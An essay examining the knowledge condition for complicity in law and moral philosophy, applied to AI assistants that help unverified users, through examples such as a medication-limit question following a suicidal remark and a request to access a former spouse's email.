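# The knowledge condition for complicity when an assistant cannot verify user intent

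## Complicity and the degrees of knowing

Complicity is responsibility that comes from contributing to a wrong or harm that someone else carries out. Criminal lawyers and moral philosophers broadly agree that the helper must also have been in some culpable state of mind. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a man who later stabs someone is usually blameless, but not if the shopkeeper heard the man announce his plan. The knowledge condition is the part of a theory of complicity that specifies what the helper must have known, foreseen or suspected. It has become a practical matter for AI assistants because they help many strangers and can confirm almost nothing about what those strangers intend.

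Early in a conversation, a user says they see no reason to go on, and the conversation then moves to other subjects. Forty messages later, the user asks for the safe limit of a common medicine without explaining why. People looking after a sick parent, nurses and the merely curious also ask the assistant this question, often in the same words. If the assistant answers and the user then uses the answer to harm themselves, whether its help was culpable depends on what it knew when it answered, and "knew" can mean several things.

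### Principal and contributor

The principal is the person who carries out the wrong or harm. The contributor, also called an accomplice or secondary actor in law, is the one whose help makes the principal's act possible or easier. In the example, the user is the principal if they mean to hurt themselves, and the assistant is the contributor. These terms fit awkwardly because the principal and the victim are then the same person, and people disagree about whether there is any wrong to be complicit in. "Principal" also has another use in this field. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the developer Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, apply it to Anthropic itself, to the businesses that build on the model and to its users.

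*Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) explains that, under Anglo-American law, a contributor must add something to the principal's wrongful conduct, with some mental state directed at the crime. Complicity is a way of becoming liable for somebody else's crime, not a separate crime. The contributor is liable because of their own act of helping, whereas in vicarious liability a parent or commanding officer answers for another person because of their relationship, without having done anything wrong.

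Complicity does not require an agreement between the accomplice and the wrongdoer. Bazargan-Forward imagines a passer-by with a grudge against a bank who sees it being robbed and distracts the officers in an approaching patrol car by pretending to need help. The passer-by is an accessory even though the robbers never learn of the help. So the lack of a shared plan between a user and an assistant does not rule out the assistant's complicity.

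Doing the harm oneself is more than complicity. The philosophers Goodin and Lepora treat people who carry out a wrong together as co-principals, each fully responsible for it. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of a bank robbery gang, in which the lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals along with those holding the guns. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) distinguishes principals from accomplices by how they cause harm. Both change what happens, but accomplices do so through what a principal then does. If a nurse asks the question in the example and the assistant gives a wrong figure that harms a patient, the error is the assistant's own, because the nurse has done no wrong for the assistant to be complicit in. OpenAI (2025), in its specification of how its assistants should behave, likewise lists incorrect medication dosages under execution errors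 and deals separately with the harm an assistant might cause by simply following instructions. Bazargan-Forward doubts that the distinction between causing and helping is fundamental. Someone who wants an enemy dead might ask a friend who is 60 per cent likely to do it, or build a machine that works 60 per cent of the time. Bazargan-Forward argues that if the enemy dies, the basis of liability is the same in both cases, namely that the person culpably acted so as to cause the death. Even if that is right, the helper's state of mind matters as much as before, because it is what makes the causing culpable.

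Failing to prevent a harm usually does not amount to complicity. If the assistant declines to give the figure and says nothing about the earlier remark, it has added nothing to what the user can do, though one may well think it should have said something. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for criminal statutes, imposes liability for merely failing to act only where the law defining the offence provides for it or where the law otherwise imposes a duty to act, as it does on the parents of infants. Gardner offers a moral explanation for the same pattern. He thinks failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, but often does not, because people are better placed to avoid their own wrongs than to stop other people's, and intervening tends to demand more and achieve less. How well placed someone is to intervene depends on their relation to the wrongdoer,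 where the wrongdoer is and how much they know. By that measure, an assistant that can only write back is worse placed than a friend in the next room, but better placed than most strangers because the user has told it something.

### Four states of mind

The Institute, a private body of American judges, practitioners and academics, adopted its Code in 1962. The Code is not law, but Herbert Wechsler, who led the drafting, writes in the foreword that it had some influence on the new criminal codes that thirty-four states enacted between 1962 and 1983. The Code recognises four culpable states of mind.

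| State of mind | The Code's definition, for a harmful result | The assistant in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | It gives the figure in order that the user should come to harm |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" | It is practically certain that the user will act on the figure and come to harm, does not want this, and answers anyway |
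| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | It notices that the earlier remark may bear on the question and gives the bare figure all the same |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and the failure to perceive it grossly deviates from reasonable care | It treats the question as though the conversation had begun there, when a reasonable agent with the same text would have connected the two |

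The four form a ladder. Where the law asks only for recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose will also do.

Purpose differs from knowledge in that the person aims at the harm. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* illustrates this with a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. The advocate is practically certain that the night guard will die but would much prefer that he survive, and so acts with knowledge but without purpose. One of the main disputes in the field is whether such knowledge is enough for complicity or the contributor must share the principal's purpose.

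Knowledge and recklessness differ in the probability they require, and the Code defines knowledge differently for results and existing facts. Knowledge of a result requires practical certainty, but knowledge of an existing fact requires only awareness of a high probability that the fact exists, unless the person actually believes that it does not. Future harm to the user is a result, and very little in a text conversation could make it practically certain. Present danger to the user, or a plan the user already has, is an existing fact. An assistant could be aware of a high probability of that fact long before the harm was anywhere near certain.

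Recklessness and negligence both require a risk that is unjustifiable as well as substantial, so the benefit of an answer also counts. Carers and nurses need the figure to keep people safe, which does much to justify a plain answer to a stranger who has said nothing else. After a remark like the one in the example, the same benefit has to outweigh a higher risk. Recklessness differs from negligence in requiring awareness of the risk. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that in the United Kingdom a person can no longer be reckless without that awareness. The American Code also requires awareness, but it judges by an external standard whether the risk was acceptable. The paper leaves open which test should govern an algorithm, and adds that courts may decide that algorithms are incapable of the higher mental states.

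That raises the question of whose state of mind matters. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks what "intent" could mean for a model, and whether to examine the model's state of mind or that of the human who delegated the decision to it. The Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, so a prosecutor applying it would have to look to the developer, the company that makes and runs the assistant. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes inferring the developer's state of mind from the goal the system was built to pursue, much as courts infer a company's intent from its policies. This approach helps little with the example conversation, because a general assistant's goal is to be useful, which is some evidence against a harmful purpose but doesn't show whether anyone or anything recognised the danger.

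*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) looks instead at what an organisation knew about the reliability of its own system. On its account, knowingly deploying a model that performs badly points to recklessness, while failing to build ways to discover its flaws points to negligence. A developer that released its assistant after its own tests showed the assistant losing track of remarks like this one would have to answer a charge of recklessness, whatever went on inside the assistant. One can call the assistant itself aware of a risk, in a functional sense, if the risk appears in its reasoning or alters what it writes. This convention leaves open whether machine awareness amounts to anything more.

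### What there is to know

The Code asks for a culpable state of mind about each material element of an offence, and a person may know one element and be quite ignorant of another. The same holds in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) imagines John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems not to be to blame. Nor does he seem to be if he knew what the button did but had no idea that Mary was there. (Either kind of ignorance might be his own fault, which is a further problem.)

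A contributor may be ignorant of three things: that their act contributes to what the principal does, that what the principal does is wrong or harmful, and who will do it and when. Goodin and Lepora's minimum standard for complicity covers contribution and wrongfulness. According to detailed notes by the blogger georgia15 on their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, and the contributor must know, or be culpable for not knowing, that their act contributes and that the principal's act is wrong. A contributor who meets this standard has a case to answer, but may have a good defence. In the formula georgia15 takes from the book, the blame before any such defence also depends on how bad the principal's wrong is, how large the contribution is and how far the contributor shared the principal's purposes.

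Someone can easily have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A bookkeeper who transfers money on instruction knows that the transfer depends on him, but may have no idea that the money is stolen. The assistant is in nearly the opposite position. It has ample information that exceeding the safe limit of a medicine is dangerous, but it cannot tell whether its answer contributes to anyone exceeding it. The answer makes a user safer if they want to stay under the limit, and it adds nothing for a user who has already read the packet.

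It is even harder to know who will act and when. A developer may be sure that some of the people who ask this question in a given year mean to harm themselves, but have no way to identify them. Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas hold that the agent must have believed that an event of exactly the kind that occurred could follow, while John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini hold that a more general belief is enough. On the looser view, John can be to blame for Mary's broken arm if he believed that somebody might be hurt. Applied to the assistant without any further limit, that view is too broad, because somebody might be hurt by any answer to the question, and the foresight requirement would be met even when a nurse is asking.

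Philosophers also disagree about how good the evidence must be. Gideon Rosen describes a man, Dorfman, who buys arsenic to poison his wife from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real and she dies. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not know what he was giving her, yet he seems exactly as blameworthy as if he had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports that, partly because of cases like this, recent writers tend to require only true belief, where older ones required knowledge. Some philosophers still require the belief to be reasonable. If Rosen is right, an assistant that concluded the user was about to come to harm, and answered anyway, cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that its evidence was weak or that it had no way to verify the user's intent.

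### The assistant's position

A pharmacist who hears the same question across a counter can see the customer's face, hear their voice, perhaps look at a prescription, and watch how they react to a follow-up question. An assistant in a text conversation has only the text. It cannot check that someone who writes as a nurse is one, and anyone can easily type a false motive. OpenAI tells its assistant to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. That is sensible, and it will help with people who are willing to say how they are. But the reply comes from the same unverified source as the request, so it can make an intent seem more or less likely but cannot confirm it.

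The pharmacist also deals with customers one at a time. An assistant receives the same words from so many people that its response works more like a policy. It will respond to the carers and the nurses as it does to the user in the example, unless something in the conversation distinguishes them.

The assistant cannot verify anything, but it has a written record of what the user has said, which few strangers have. Philosophers disagree about whether holding information without thinking about it counts as awareness. Some require the belief to be consciously in mind at the moment of acting, while others think it is enough that the person holds the belief and could recall it. In favour of the second view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a babysitter who forgets an infant's dietary restrictions and feeds the infant something she is allergic to. The babysitter seems blameworthy even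 though the restrictions never crossed her mind.

The babysitter can at least claim to have forgotten the earlier remark. In most conversations with an assistant, a remark made forty messages ago is still part of the text from which the assistant composes its reply. The remark may suggest a reason for the later question but doesn't prove it, since people can say such things and then ask about medicines for unrelated reasons. Still, an assistant that never connects the two had the information, which brings its case closer to negligence than to innocent ignorance.

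## Whether knowledge is enough or a shared purpose is needed

An assistant may infer from a user's earlier remark that a later question is meant to further some harm, and answer anyway without wanting anyone to be harmed. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a helper in that position is complicit. Some hold that knowing what the help is for is enough. Others think the helper must also want the wrong to succeed, or at least take part in it as a shared project.

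Suppose a man asks an assistant how to get into an email account without the password. Several messages in, he mentions that the account is his former wife's and that she changed the password to keep him out. If the assistant gives him the next step, it knows that it is helping and that what he is doing is wrong, but it has no interest in whether he reads her mail.

### Knowledge as the minimum

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, would count this as complicity, since their minimum standard requires only that a helper contributes voluntarily and either knows about the contribution and the wrong or is culpably ignorant of them. They leave out purpose because complicity consists in contributing to someone else's wrong, and a contribution has its effect whatever the contributor hopes for. Wanting the wrong to happen is a further fault that adds to the blame, but it isn't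 necessary for complicity.

Suppose a patient pays a doctor for a prescription that she will use to deceive her husband. The doctor wants the fee and has no view about the marriage. Knowing about the deceit and knowing that the prescription helps is enough to make the doctor complicit. The doctor is not complicit if the patient has said nothing about the deceit and a careful doctor would not have suspected it.

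Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, states the same test in terms of reasonable belief. In Katz's example, Aisha is admiring a dress on a stall when the seller tells her that he owns slaves, many of them children, who make his dresses. If she buys the dress, her money supports his business and she is complicit in slavery, even though she only wanted a dress.

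Lepora and Goodin's formula for how much blame follows, as Reagle sets it out, runs:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, BF is how bad the principal's wrong is, CF is the size of the contribution, and SP is how far the contributor shares the principal's purpose. RF is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on voluntariness (V), knowledge of contribution (Kc) and knowledge of wrongness (Kw). A contributor who lacks either kind of knowledge is not complicit. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame, because voluntariness is zero.

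The two knowledge terms can differ within one conversation. Before the man mentions his former wife, the assistant knows that its answers help him into the account, but has little reason to think that he is doing wrong. His remark raises Kw sharply without changing Kc.

Suppose the badness is 10, the contribution is 0.2, and the helper is fully responsible (RF = 1). With no shared purpose, the blame is 2. If the helper shares the purpose to degree 3, the blame rises to 5, so sharing the purpose can add more blame than helping does. Oddly, the second term includes neither badness nor contribution, so sharing the purpose of a petty theft adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a murder, unless one scores SP higher for worse purposes.

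Critics can fairly object that this view makes almost everyone complicit in something. It would include a taxi driver who knowingly takes a regular customer to meet his mistress. Lepora and Goodin can reply that a small contribution to a small wrong earns little blame, and that a complicit act may still be the right one. They were concerned with humanitarian agencies, which sometimes have to supply a warlord to feed the starving. They would sooner call that a justified contribution to wrongdoing than, as Reagle quotes them, "deny that you are doing anything wrong at all". This is a good reply about how to judge people, but it is less useful to an assistant that must answer or decline, because slight blame doesn't determine which it should do.

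### Joining in, causing and authorising

According to Bazargan-Forward, Christopher Kutz denies that an accomplice must make any causal contribution and bases liability on "participatory intentions", which are intentions to do one's part in something that several people do together. The premise is that people are accountable for what they join in, even if it would have happened without them.

A case from Bazargan-Forward shows the appeal of Kutz's view. A villain asks criminals for donations to hire a hitman and receives hundreds of small gifts, which add up to far more than the job costs. No single gift decides whether the murder takes place, and one donor's money may go unused. Yet every donor seems complicit, and Kutz can explain this by the fact that each of them meant to take part.

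It is hard to say whether an assistant ever has such an intention. An assistant ordinarily works towards whatever goal the user states, and if that counts as joining in, it joins in nearly everything it helps with. But it can only join the project it has been told about. As long as the man seems to be locked out of his own account, the shared project is recovering a lost password, not reading someone else's mail.

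Katz doubts that ordinary dealings amount to joint action. A shopper who buys a dress from a large retailer has not obviously acted jointly with the company or its other customers. A follower of Kutz could accept that a customer is not an accomplice, but then Aisha is not one either, which many people will find hard to believe. Katz also thinks causation can explain cases like the surplus donations. If ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man and ten rocks would have killed him, each thrower still contributed to his death, because any one of the rocks could have been decisive if most of the others had missed.

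Gardner also holds that complicity requires a causal contribution, so someone who lends a burglar tools that don't help with the burglary has only tried to be an accomplice. He leaves open what the helper must know or intend. He also answers the arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. Gardner accepts this defence only if the dealer sells in order to prevent those other sales, which he plainly does not. Developers can make a similar defence, that the information is on any help page. This may show that the assistant's contribution was small. On Gardner's reasoning, though, it justifies the answer only if the assistant answered because the information was available elsewhere, for instance to keep the user from finding a version without the safety warnings.

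Bazargan-Forward treats most accomplices as people who culpably cause a harm through someone else, and adds a second ground for liability in cases like the donors'. When one person agrees to act for another's ends, the person who authorised the action becomes liable for what the other foreseeably does in pursuing them. The donors accepted the villain's promise to hire a killer, so the villain acts on their behalf. Bazargan-Forward answers the objection that accepting a promise is too slight to make anyone liable for murder by arguing that authorisation comes in degrees and that a grave enough purpose can strengthen even an informal agreement.

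With an assistant, the user has the authority, because the user makes the request and the assistant carries it out. This second ground might therefore make the user answerable for what the assistant does, but not the assistant for what the user does. The assistant's complicity would have to rest on culpable causing, and the original dispute was about what makes causing culpable.

### Whether recklessness could be enough

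According to Kadish's *Reckless Complicity* (1997), the law usually requires accomplices to intend their actions to help or encourage the other person's crime, which excludes helpers who only risk doing so. This rule is puzzling because someone who kills through their own recklessness commits a serious crime, while someone who recklessly gives another person the means to kill generally does not share in that person's crime.

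In earlier work, Kadish gave a reason for treating helpers separately. As Bazargan-Forward reports it, one can influence another person's voluntary act but cannot cause it, since that person could always have chosen otherwise. Bazargan-Forward rejects this as bad metaphysics. Gardner also rejects it, arguing that a hitman's change of mind after getting the go-ahead is no different causally from a change in the wind after one has thrown a ball. If they are right, the presence of a free agent between the help and the harm does not show that recklessness is insufficient for complicity.

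A remaining practical objection is that a rule against reckless help might seem to condemn everyone who sells cars, knives or alcohol, since they all know that some customer may do harm with them. Recklessness covers only substantial and unjustified risks, which answers part of this objection. One could also limit the rule to help that makes the wrong possible, excluding help that only makes it easier. Hurd and Moore (2016), in *Untying the Gordian Knot of Mens Rea Requirements for Accomplices*, propose that an accomplice must have whatever state of mind the crime requires of a principal, and that a separate defence, a "shopkeeper's privilege", should protect ordinary trade. They mention a related suggestion by George Fletcher that a supplier who merely fails to change a regular practice of selling has omitted to act rather than actively helped. An assistant that tells a worried user the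 same safe limit it tells everyone looks much like Fletcher's supplier, unlike one that adapts its answer to a plan the user has just described.

Capps, in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, thinks the search for the mental state an accomplice needs is misguided. Kutz argues for intention, Kimberly Ferzan for knowledge and Larry Alexander for recklessness, while several other scholars reject all three. Capps blames the disagreement on a shared assumption that the law should punish accomplices for what the principal did. This assumption leads to harsh results, such as the murder conviction of a gang member who took part in an argument during which another member unexpectedly drew a gun and shot someone. Capps would judge helpers only by their own acts and states of mind. In this report's example, the judgment would then depend largely on what wrong the assistant committed by answering, given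 what it knew at the time. That question is clearer, but answering it requires an account of which answers are wrongs in themselves, and there is no settled account for conversation.

### The split in American law

American judges divided over the same question in cases about counterfeit money and stolen silver. In *United States v. Peoni*, Hand (1938) had to decide whether a man who sold counterfeit notes was an accessory to a later buyer's possession of them. Peoni sold the notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey, and the police arrested Dorsey as he tried to pass them. All three knew that the notes were counterfeit. The prosecution argued that Peoni had put the notes into circulation and knew that Regno would probably sell them on. Hand thought that would be enough in a civil case but not in a criminal one, and the court overturned Peoni's conviction.

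Hand's test requires an accessory to take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and to "seek by his action to make it succeed". Kagan (2014), in *Rosemond v. United States*, still treats those words as the canonical statement of the required state of mind. Peoni is a fair example of the indifferent helper because he had no evident reason to care who held the notes after Regno.

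Two years later Parker (1940), in *Backun v. United States*, took the opposite view. Backun sold stolen silverware to Zucker in New York for $1,400, well below its value and partly on credit. Second-hand silver did not sell in New York, and Backun knew that Zucker would take it to pawnbrokers in the South. Taking stolen goods across state lines was a federal crime if they were worth $5,000 or more. Parker reasoned that someone who sells a gun to a buyer he knows is planning a murder would hardly escape conviction by showing that he had received the full price. Such a seller could refuse, so by selling he assents to the crime. Parker saw no difference in principle between that seller and anyone else who sells goods knowing that the buyer will use them to commit a felony.

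*Backun* is weaker authority for the knowledge view than this reasoning suggests. Parker also found evidence that Backun sold the silver to Zucker because he wanted it to go south, and said that this would establish guilt even if a knowing sale did not. The court then ordered a new trial because the prosecution had not proved the value of the stolen pieces.

Parker's gun seller is still the hardest case for anyone who thinks complicity requires purpose. Defenders of Hand's test can say that it protects ordinary commerce, and that a legislature can create a lesser offence for knowing helpers, as New York has done with criminal facilitation. They can also appeal to the principle of double effect, which holds that a harm one merely foresees may be easier to justify than a harm one intends. None of this explains why the gun seller, who could have prevented a murder by declining a sale, should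 not count as an accomplice to it.

Like Hand, the Model Penal Code requires the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. Hurd and Moore note that Herbert Wechsler's 1953 draft would have accepted knowledge where the help was substantial, but the Institute outvoted him. The Code is also less strict than it first appears, because the purpose requirement applies to the principal's conduct and not to its result. A helper who wants an illegal street race to go ahead but wants nobody hurt can be an accomplice to a reckless killing if a bystander dies and the helper was reckless about that danger.

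### The answering service

Most suppliers have no evident purpose beyond being paid, so a court that requires intent has to infer it. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), Fleming set out how a Californian court might do so. Police investigating call girls had noticed that three of them used the same telephone answering service, run by Louis Lauria. In January 1965 a policewoman, Stella Weeks, signed up and hinted broadly to the office manager that she was a prostitute who wanted to avoid the police, and the manager assured her that the service was discreet. In February Weeks complained to Lauria himself that the service had lost her two customers, whom she called tricks. Lauria defended the service, said his business was taking messages, and did not take up her hints that she needed more customers.

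After his arrest in April, Lauria protested that a competitor had 60 to 70 prostitutes on its board while he had only nine or ten. He kept separate records on these customers, which he would show to police who gave him a specific name, and he tolerated the women as long as they paid their bills. He told the grand jury he knew that one of them, Terry, was a prostitute because he had used her services, and that she was paying for 500 calls a month. The grand jury indicted him and the three women for conspiracy to commit prostitution. The trial court threw out the indictment, and the prosecution appealed.

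Fleming readily found that Lauria knew particular customers were prostitutes. That knowledge was more specific than that of a platform accused, as in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, of knowing only that terrorists were somewhere among its users. But conspiracy also required an intent to further the crime. Fleming thought the simplest proof of intent would be direct evidence, such as a supplier's advice on how to use the goods illegally. This matters a good deal for assistants because they supply advice. Lauria could pass on messages without discussing prostitution, but an assistant that tells the man how to keep his former wife from noticing the intrusion has given advice about the wrong itself, so nobody needs to infer intent from the surrounding circumstances.

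Without direct evidence, Fleming allowed a court to infer intent from knowledge in three circumstances.

The supplier may have a stake in the venture. In an English case, a man let a room to a prostitute for the night hours at a grossly inflated rent, and the court held that a jury could find that he was living on her earnings. Lauria charged his ordinary rates. A developer that charges every subscriber the same has no special interest in the harmful requests, and a general wish to keep users talking does not give it a stake in what they do afterwards. A service that charged extra for answers other assistants refuse to give would be in a position much closer to the landlord's.

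The goods may have no legitimate use. Fleming's examples include wired racing information that served only illegal bookmakers, and a directory that consisted almost entirely of prostitutes' advertisements. Answering services had honest customers, including nurses, entertainers and photographic models. Information about a medicine's safe limit also has honest uses, as does most of what people ask an assistant for. Sometimes, however, goods with honest uses have none for a particular customer. In 1763 Lord Mansfield upheld charges against an attorney who drew up papers apprenticing a girl to Sir Francis Delaval, supposedly to learn music. Apprenticeship papers were ordinary, but the attorney must have known that Sir Francis had no means of teaching music. Similarly, instructions for recovering an account lose their honest use for this man once he explains whose account it is.

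Lastly, the quantity may be out of proportion to any legitimate demand, or illegal sales may make up much of the supplier's business. Fleming relied on *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug wholesaler sold a small-town doctor more than 300 times the morphine his practice would normally need. By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court cleared the defendants in *United States v. Falcone* (1940), who had sold sugar, yeast and cans, some of which reached illegal distillers. An assistant would be in the wholesaler's position if one user asked it for two hundred differently worded customer reviews of the same restaurant. Few general assistants could have a high proportion of illegal business, though a product built for writing false reviews might have little other business.

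None of the three applied to Lauria, and the court affirmed the dismissal. Fleming thought that knowledge alone might be enough for more serious crimes, such as when the operator of an answering service knew that customers were using it to extort ransom, distribute heroin or pass counterfeit money, or when someone sold petrol knowing that the buyer was making Molotov cocktails for terrorist use. He held that knowledge alone was not enough for misdemeanours, but left open whether it was always enough for felonies.

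The remark about serious crime makes more sense as a rule that knowledge is enough when the harm is grave than as an account of how to infer intent. The gravity of a crime is poor evidence that a supplier wanted it to happen. If anything, an ordinary shopkeeper is less likely to want an arson attack than an evening's prostitution. Under this rule, which an assistant could apply in practice, knowingly helping with a grave wrong is enough for complicity, while complicity in a minor one requires some further sign of intent.

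### When the knowledge arrives

Lauria knew about his customers for as long as he served them, but an assistant may learn the decisive fact late in a conversation, after it has given most of the help. *Rosemond* dealt with a similar problem. Justus Rosemond went with two others to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. One of the buyers punched a seller and ran off with the drugs. Someone from the sellers' car fired at the fleeing men, and witnesses disagreed about who it was. The prosecution argued that even if Rosemond had not fired, he had aided and abetted the use of a gun in a drug deal.

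Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, held that Rosemond could be guilty without helping with the gun itself, but only if he knew beforehand that one of the others would be armed. An accomplice who learns of the gun in advance, when he can still object or leave, and goes ahead anyway shows an intent to help with an armed deal. If he learns of it only when it goes off, he may already have given all his help. The knowledge must therefore come while he can still act on it, "most notably, opt to walk away". The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back to the lower court.

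Justice Alito, whose partial dissent appears on FindLaw, pointed out that on the majority's own reasoning a person can acquire "advance" knowledge after the venture has begun, provided there is still a realistic chance to get out. This is the natural reading for a conversation, because each reply is a separate act of help and the assistant can nearly always decline to write the next one. If a reasonable assistant would have suspected nothing before the man's remark about his former wife, the remark does not make the earlier answers culpable. Any help after the remark is given with knowledge. Having already explained most of the steps does not excuse the assistant for continuing, because unlike Rosemond it has no confederates and faces no danger in stopping.

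But stopping can sometimes endanger somebody else. Kagan imagined an accomplice who agreed to a sale on condition that nobody brought a gun, then noticed one in a colleague's jacket during the exchange. Running away might start a shooting, and quietly finishing the sale might be the safest course. She thought a jury could find that this person never intended an armed sale. Alito objected that she had confused intent with motive. A man who steals bread to feed his family intends to steal it, and his reason belongs in a defence of necessity.

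The same disagreement applies to assistants. Suppose a user has taken apart a gas heater with the assistant's guidance and then reveals that he means to leave it faulty for his tenant. Stopping at once could leave the gas supply open. If the assistant tells him how to shut off the gas and make the heater safe, Kagan could say that it does not intend to further his plan, and Alito could say that any such intent is justified. Both arguments would support giving those instructions, but not instructions that only help him deceive the tenant.

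An assistant may also be able to undo some of its help. Lepora and Goodin count reversibility among the things that determine how large a contribution is. In an ordinary chat, the assistant cannot take back what the user has read. But if it has set up a program on the man's computer to collect his former wife's mail, it may be able to switch the program off. Leaving the program running after he explains himself looks more like continuing to help than like failing to prevent a wrong.

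### Three helpers compared

The views lead to different conclusions about three versions of the email case, each with a different helper. The first helper knows that the account is the former wife's and does not care. The second is 60 per cent sure that it belongs to someone else. The third learns the truth only after giving the last step.

| What the view requires | Indifferent | 60 per cent sure | Learns too late |
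|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, or culpable ignorance: Lepora and Goodin | Complicit | Probably complicit, with less blame | Not complicit, unless it should have known sooner |
| Joining in: Kutz | Only if helping him counts as taking part | Depends on what it meant to take part in | Not complicit in reading her mail |
| Culpable causing: Bazargan-Forward | Complicit | Complicit if taking the risk was culpable | Not complicit, unless its ignorance was culpable |
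| Recklessness: Alexander | Complicit | Complicit if nothing justified the risk | Not complicit, unless it had noticed the risk |
| Purpose: Hand | Not complicit | Not complicit | Not complicit |
| Knowledge plus a sign of intent, or a grave crime: Fleming | Depends on the sign or the crime | Knowledge itself is in doubt | Not complicit |

*Rosemond* does not settle the first case. Kagan was describing active participants in a crime when she seemed to treat knowledge as enough, writing that it does not matter whether someone joins "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". In a footnote that FindLaw reproduces, the Court expressly declined to decide about a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". An assistant that answers whoever writes to it is more like the shop owner than like Rosemond. As far as anyone can tell, it also usually has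 no wish for or against the harm. A strict purpose test would therefore clear assistants almost every time, however much they knew. That may be tolerable in a rule about prison sentences, but it is a poor standard for deciding what an assistant ought to do.

The case of a helper who is 60 per cent sure shows that purpose and probability can substitute for each other. Bazargan-Forward's would-be murderer thought it only 60 per cent likely that his friend would kill for him, but nobody would excuse him for that, because he wanted the death. Without such a purpose, the probability matters much more. If Kw is treated as 0.6 and multiplied, Lepora and Goodin's formula gives a helper who does not share the purpose 60 per cent of the blame he would bear if he were certain. A test that requires knowledge may give him none. Recklessness suits this helper best, because it depends on whether anything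 justified running the risk. In the email case, the assistant could have sent the man to the provider's own recovery process, which checks who owns the account. That would have helped an honest user with almost no downside, so a 60 per cent chance of helping an intruder is hard to justify.

On every view, a helper who learns of the purpose only afterward is not complicit, as long as the ignorance was innocent and the help had ended by then. A human accomplice can dispute when he found out, but the transcript of a conversation shows which answers the assistant gave before the man mentioned his former wife.

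## When the person at risk is the user

In most of the cases discussed so far, the helper assisted a wrongdoer. A user who says they see no reason to go on, and forty messages later asks for the safe limit of a medicine, may not be one. Even if they mean to hurt themselves, they may be ill or desperate, and few people today would accuse them of wronging anyone. Theories that derive the helper's guilt from the principal's wrong therefore struggle to explain why helping such a user hurt themselves would be culpable.

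### The missing wrong

Lepora and Goodin's minimum standard requires that the helper know, or be culpable for not knowing, that the principal's act is wrong. If the act isn't wrong, nobody can know that it is, so the standard can't be met. Their formula for blame also gives zero in this case. Its first term disappears when the badness of the principal's wrong is zero, however large the contribution. So does the second, which multiplies shared purpose by the contributor's responsibility, because that responsibility depends on knowing of a wrong. The formula therefore assigns no blame even to someone who gave a desperate stranger the means to kill themselves and hoped they would die, which hardly anyone will accept.

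Suicide could count as the wrong that complicity requires if, as Kant and several religious traditions held, it violates a duty to oneself or to God. But the helper's guilt would then depend on condemning the person who died, and most people would blame the helper for failing that person, not for joining in a misdeed. Complicity could instead cover contributions to any harm, wrongful or not, but it would then include climbing instructors and motorcycle dealers, who know they help adults take serious risks.

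Prosecutors in Minnesota met the same difficulty in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, who had sent messages urging two people to end their lives. The state argued that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect the messages because they were part of a crime or incited one. Anderson (2014), in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel*, pointed out that suicide was no longer a crime in Minnesota, which had repealed its law against suicide in 1911, or in England or Canada, where the two people lived. The state also argued that the messages were part of the crime of assisting suicide. Anderson called this circular because it defended a ban on speech on the ground that the speech broke the ban.

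### A choice that is not free

One possible response is to deny that a person in crisis is really choosing. On Gardner's account, accomplices make a difference through what a principal then does. If the person at risk cannot choose freely, there is no responsible principal between the help and the harm, and the helper is less like an accomplice than like someone who hands a lit firework to a toddler.

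In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and he does not desire to fall. Mill limited this to cases where the harm is certain. Where there is only a danger, he thought people should warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect properly. This exception is more relevant to a user in crisis than the bridge example is, because such a person usually knows the risk but may not be in a state to decide whether to take it.

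Philosophers call Mill's position soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this, for the state, as the view that interference is justified only when needed to find out whether the person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. A soft paternalist may hold the man at the bridge long enough to learn whether he knows its condition, but must let him go if he knows and freely chooses to cross. A hard paternalist may sometimes stop him even then.

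The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made the soft view part of a theory of criminal law. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that preventing people from harming themselves is a good reason for a prohibition if, and only if, their conduct is "less than substantially voluntary". Feinberg also thought that more serious and less reversible harms require a more voluntary choice. By that standard, few decisions people make in a suicidal crisis would count as voluntary enough.

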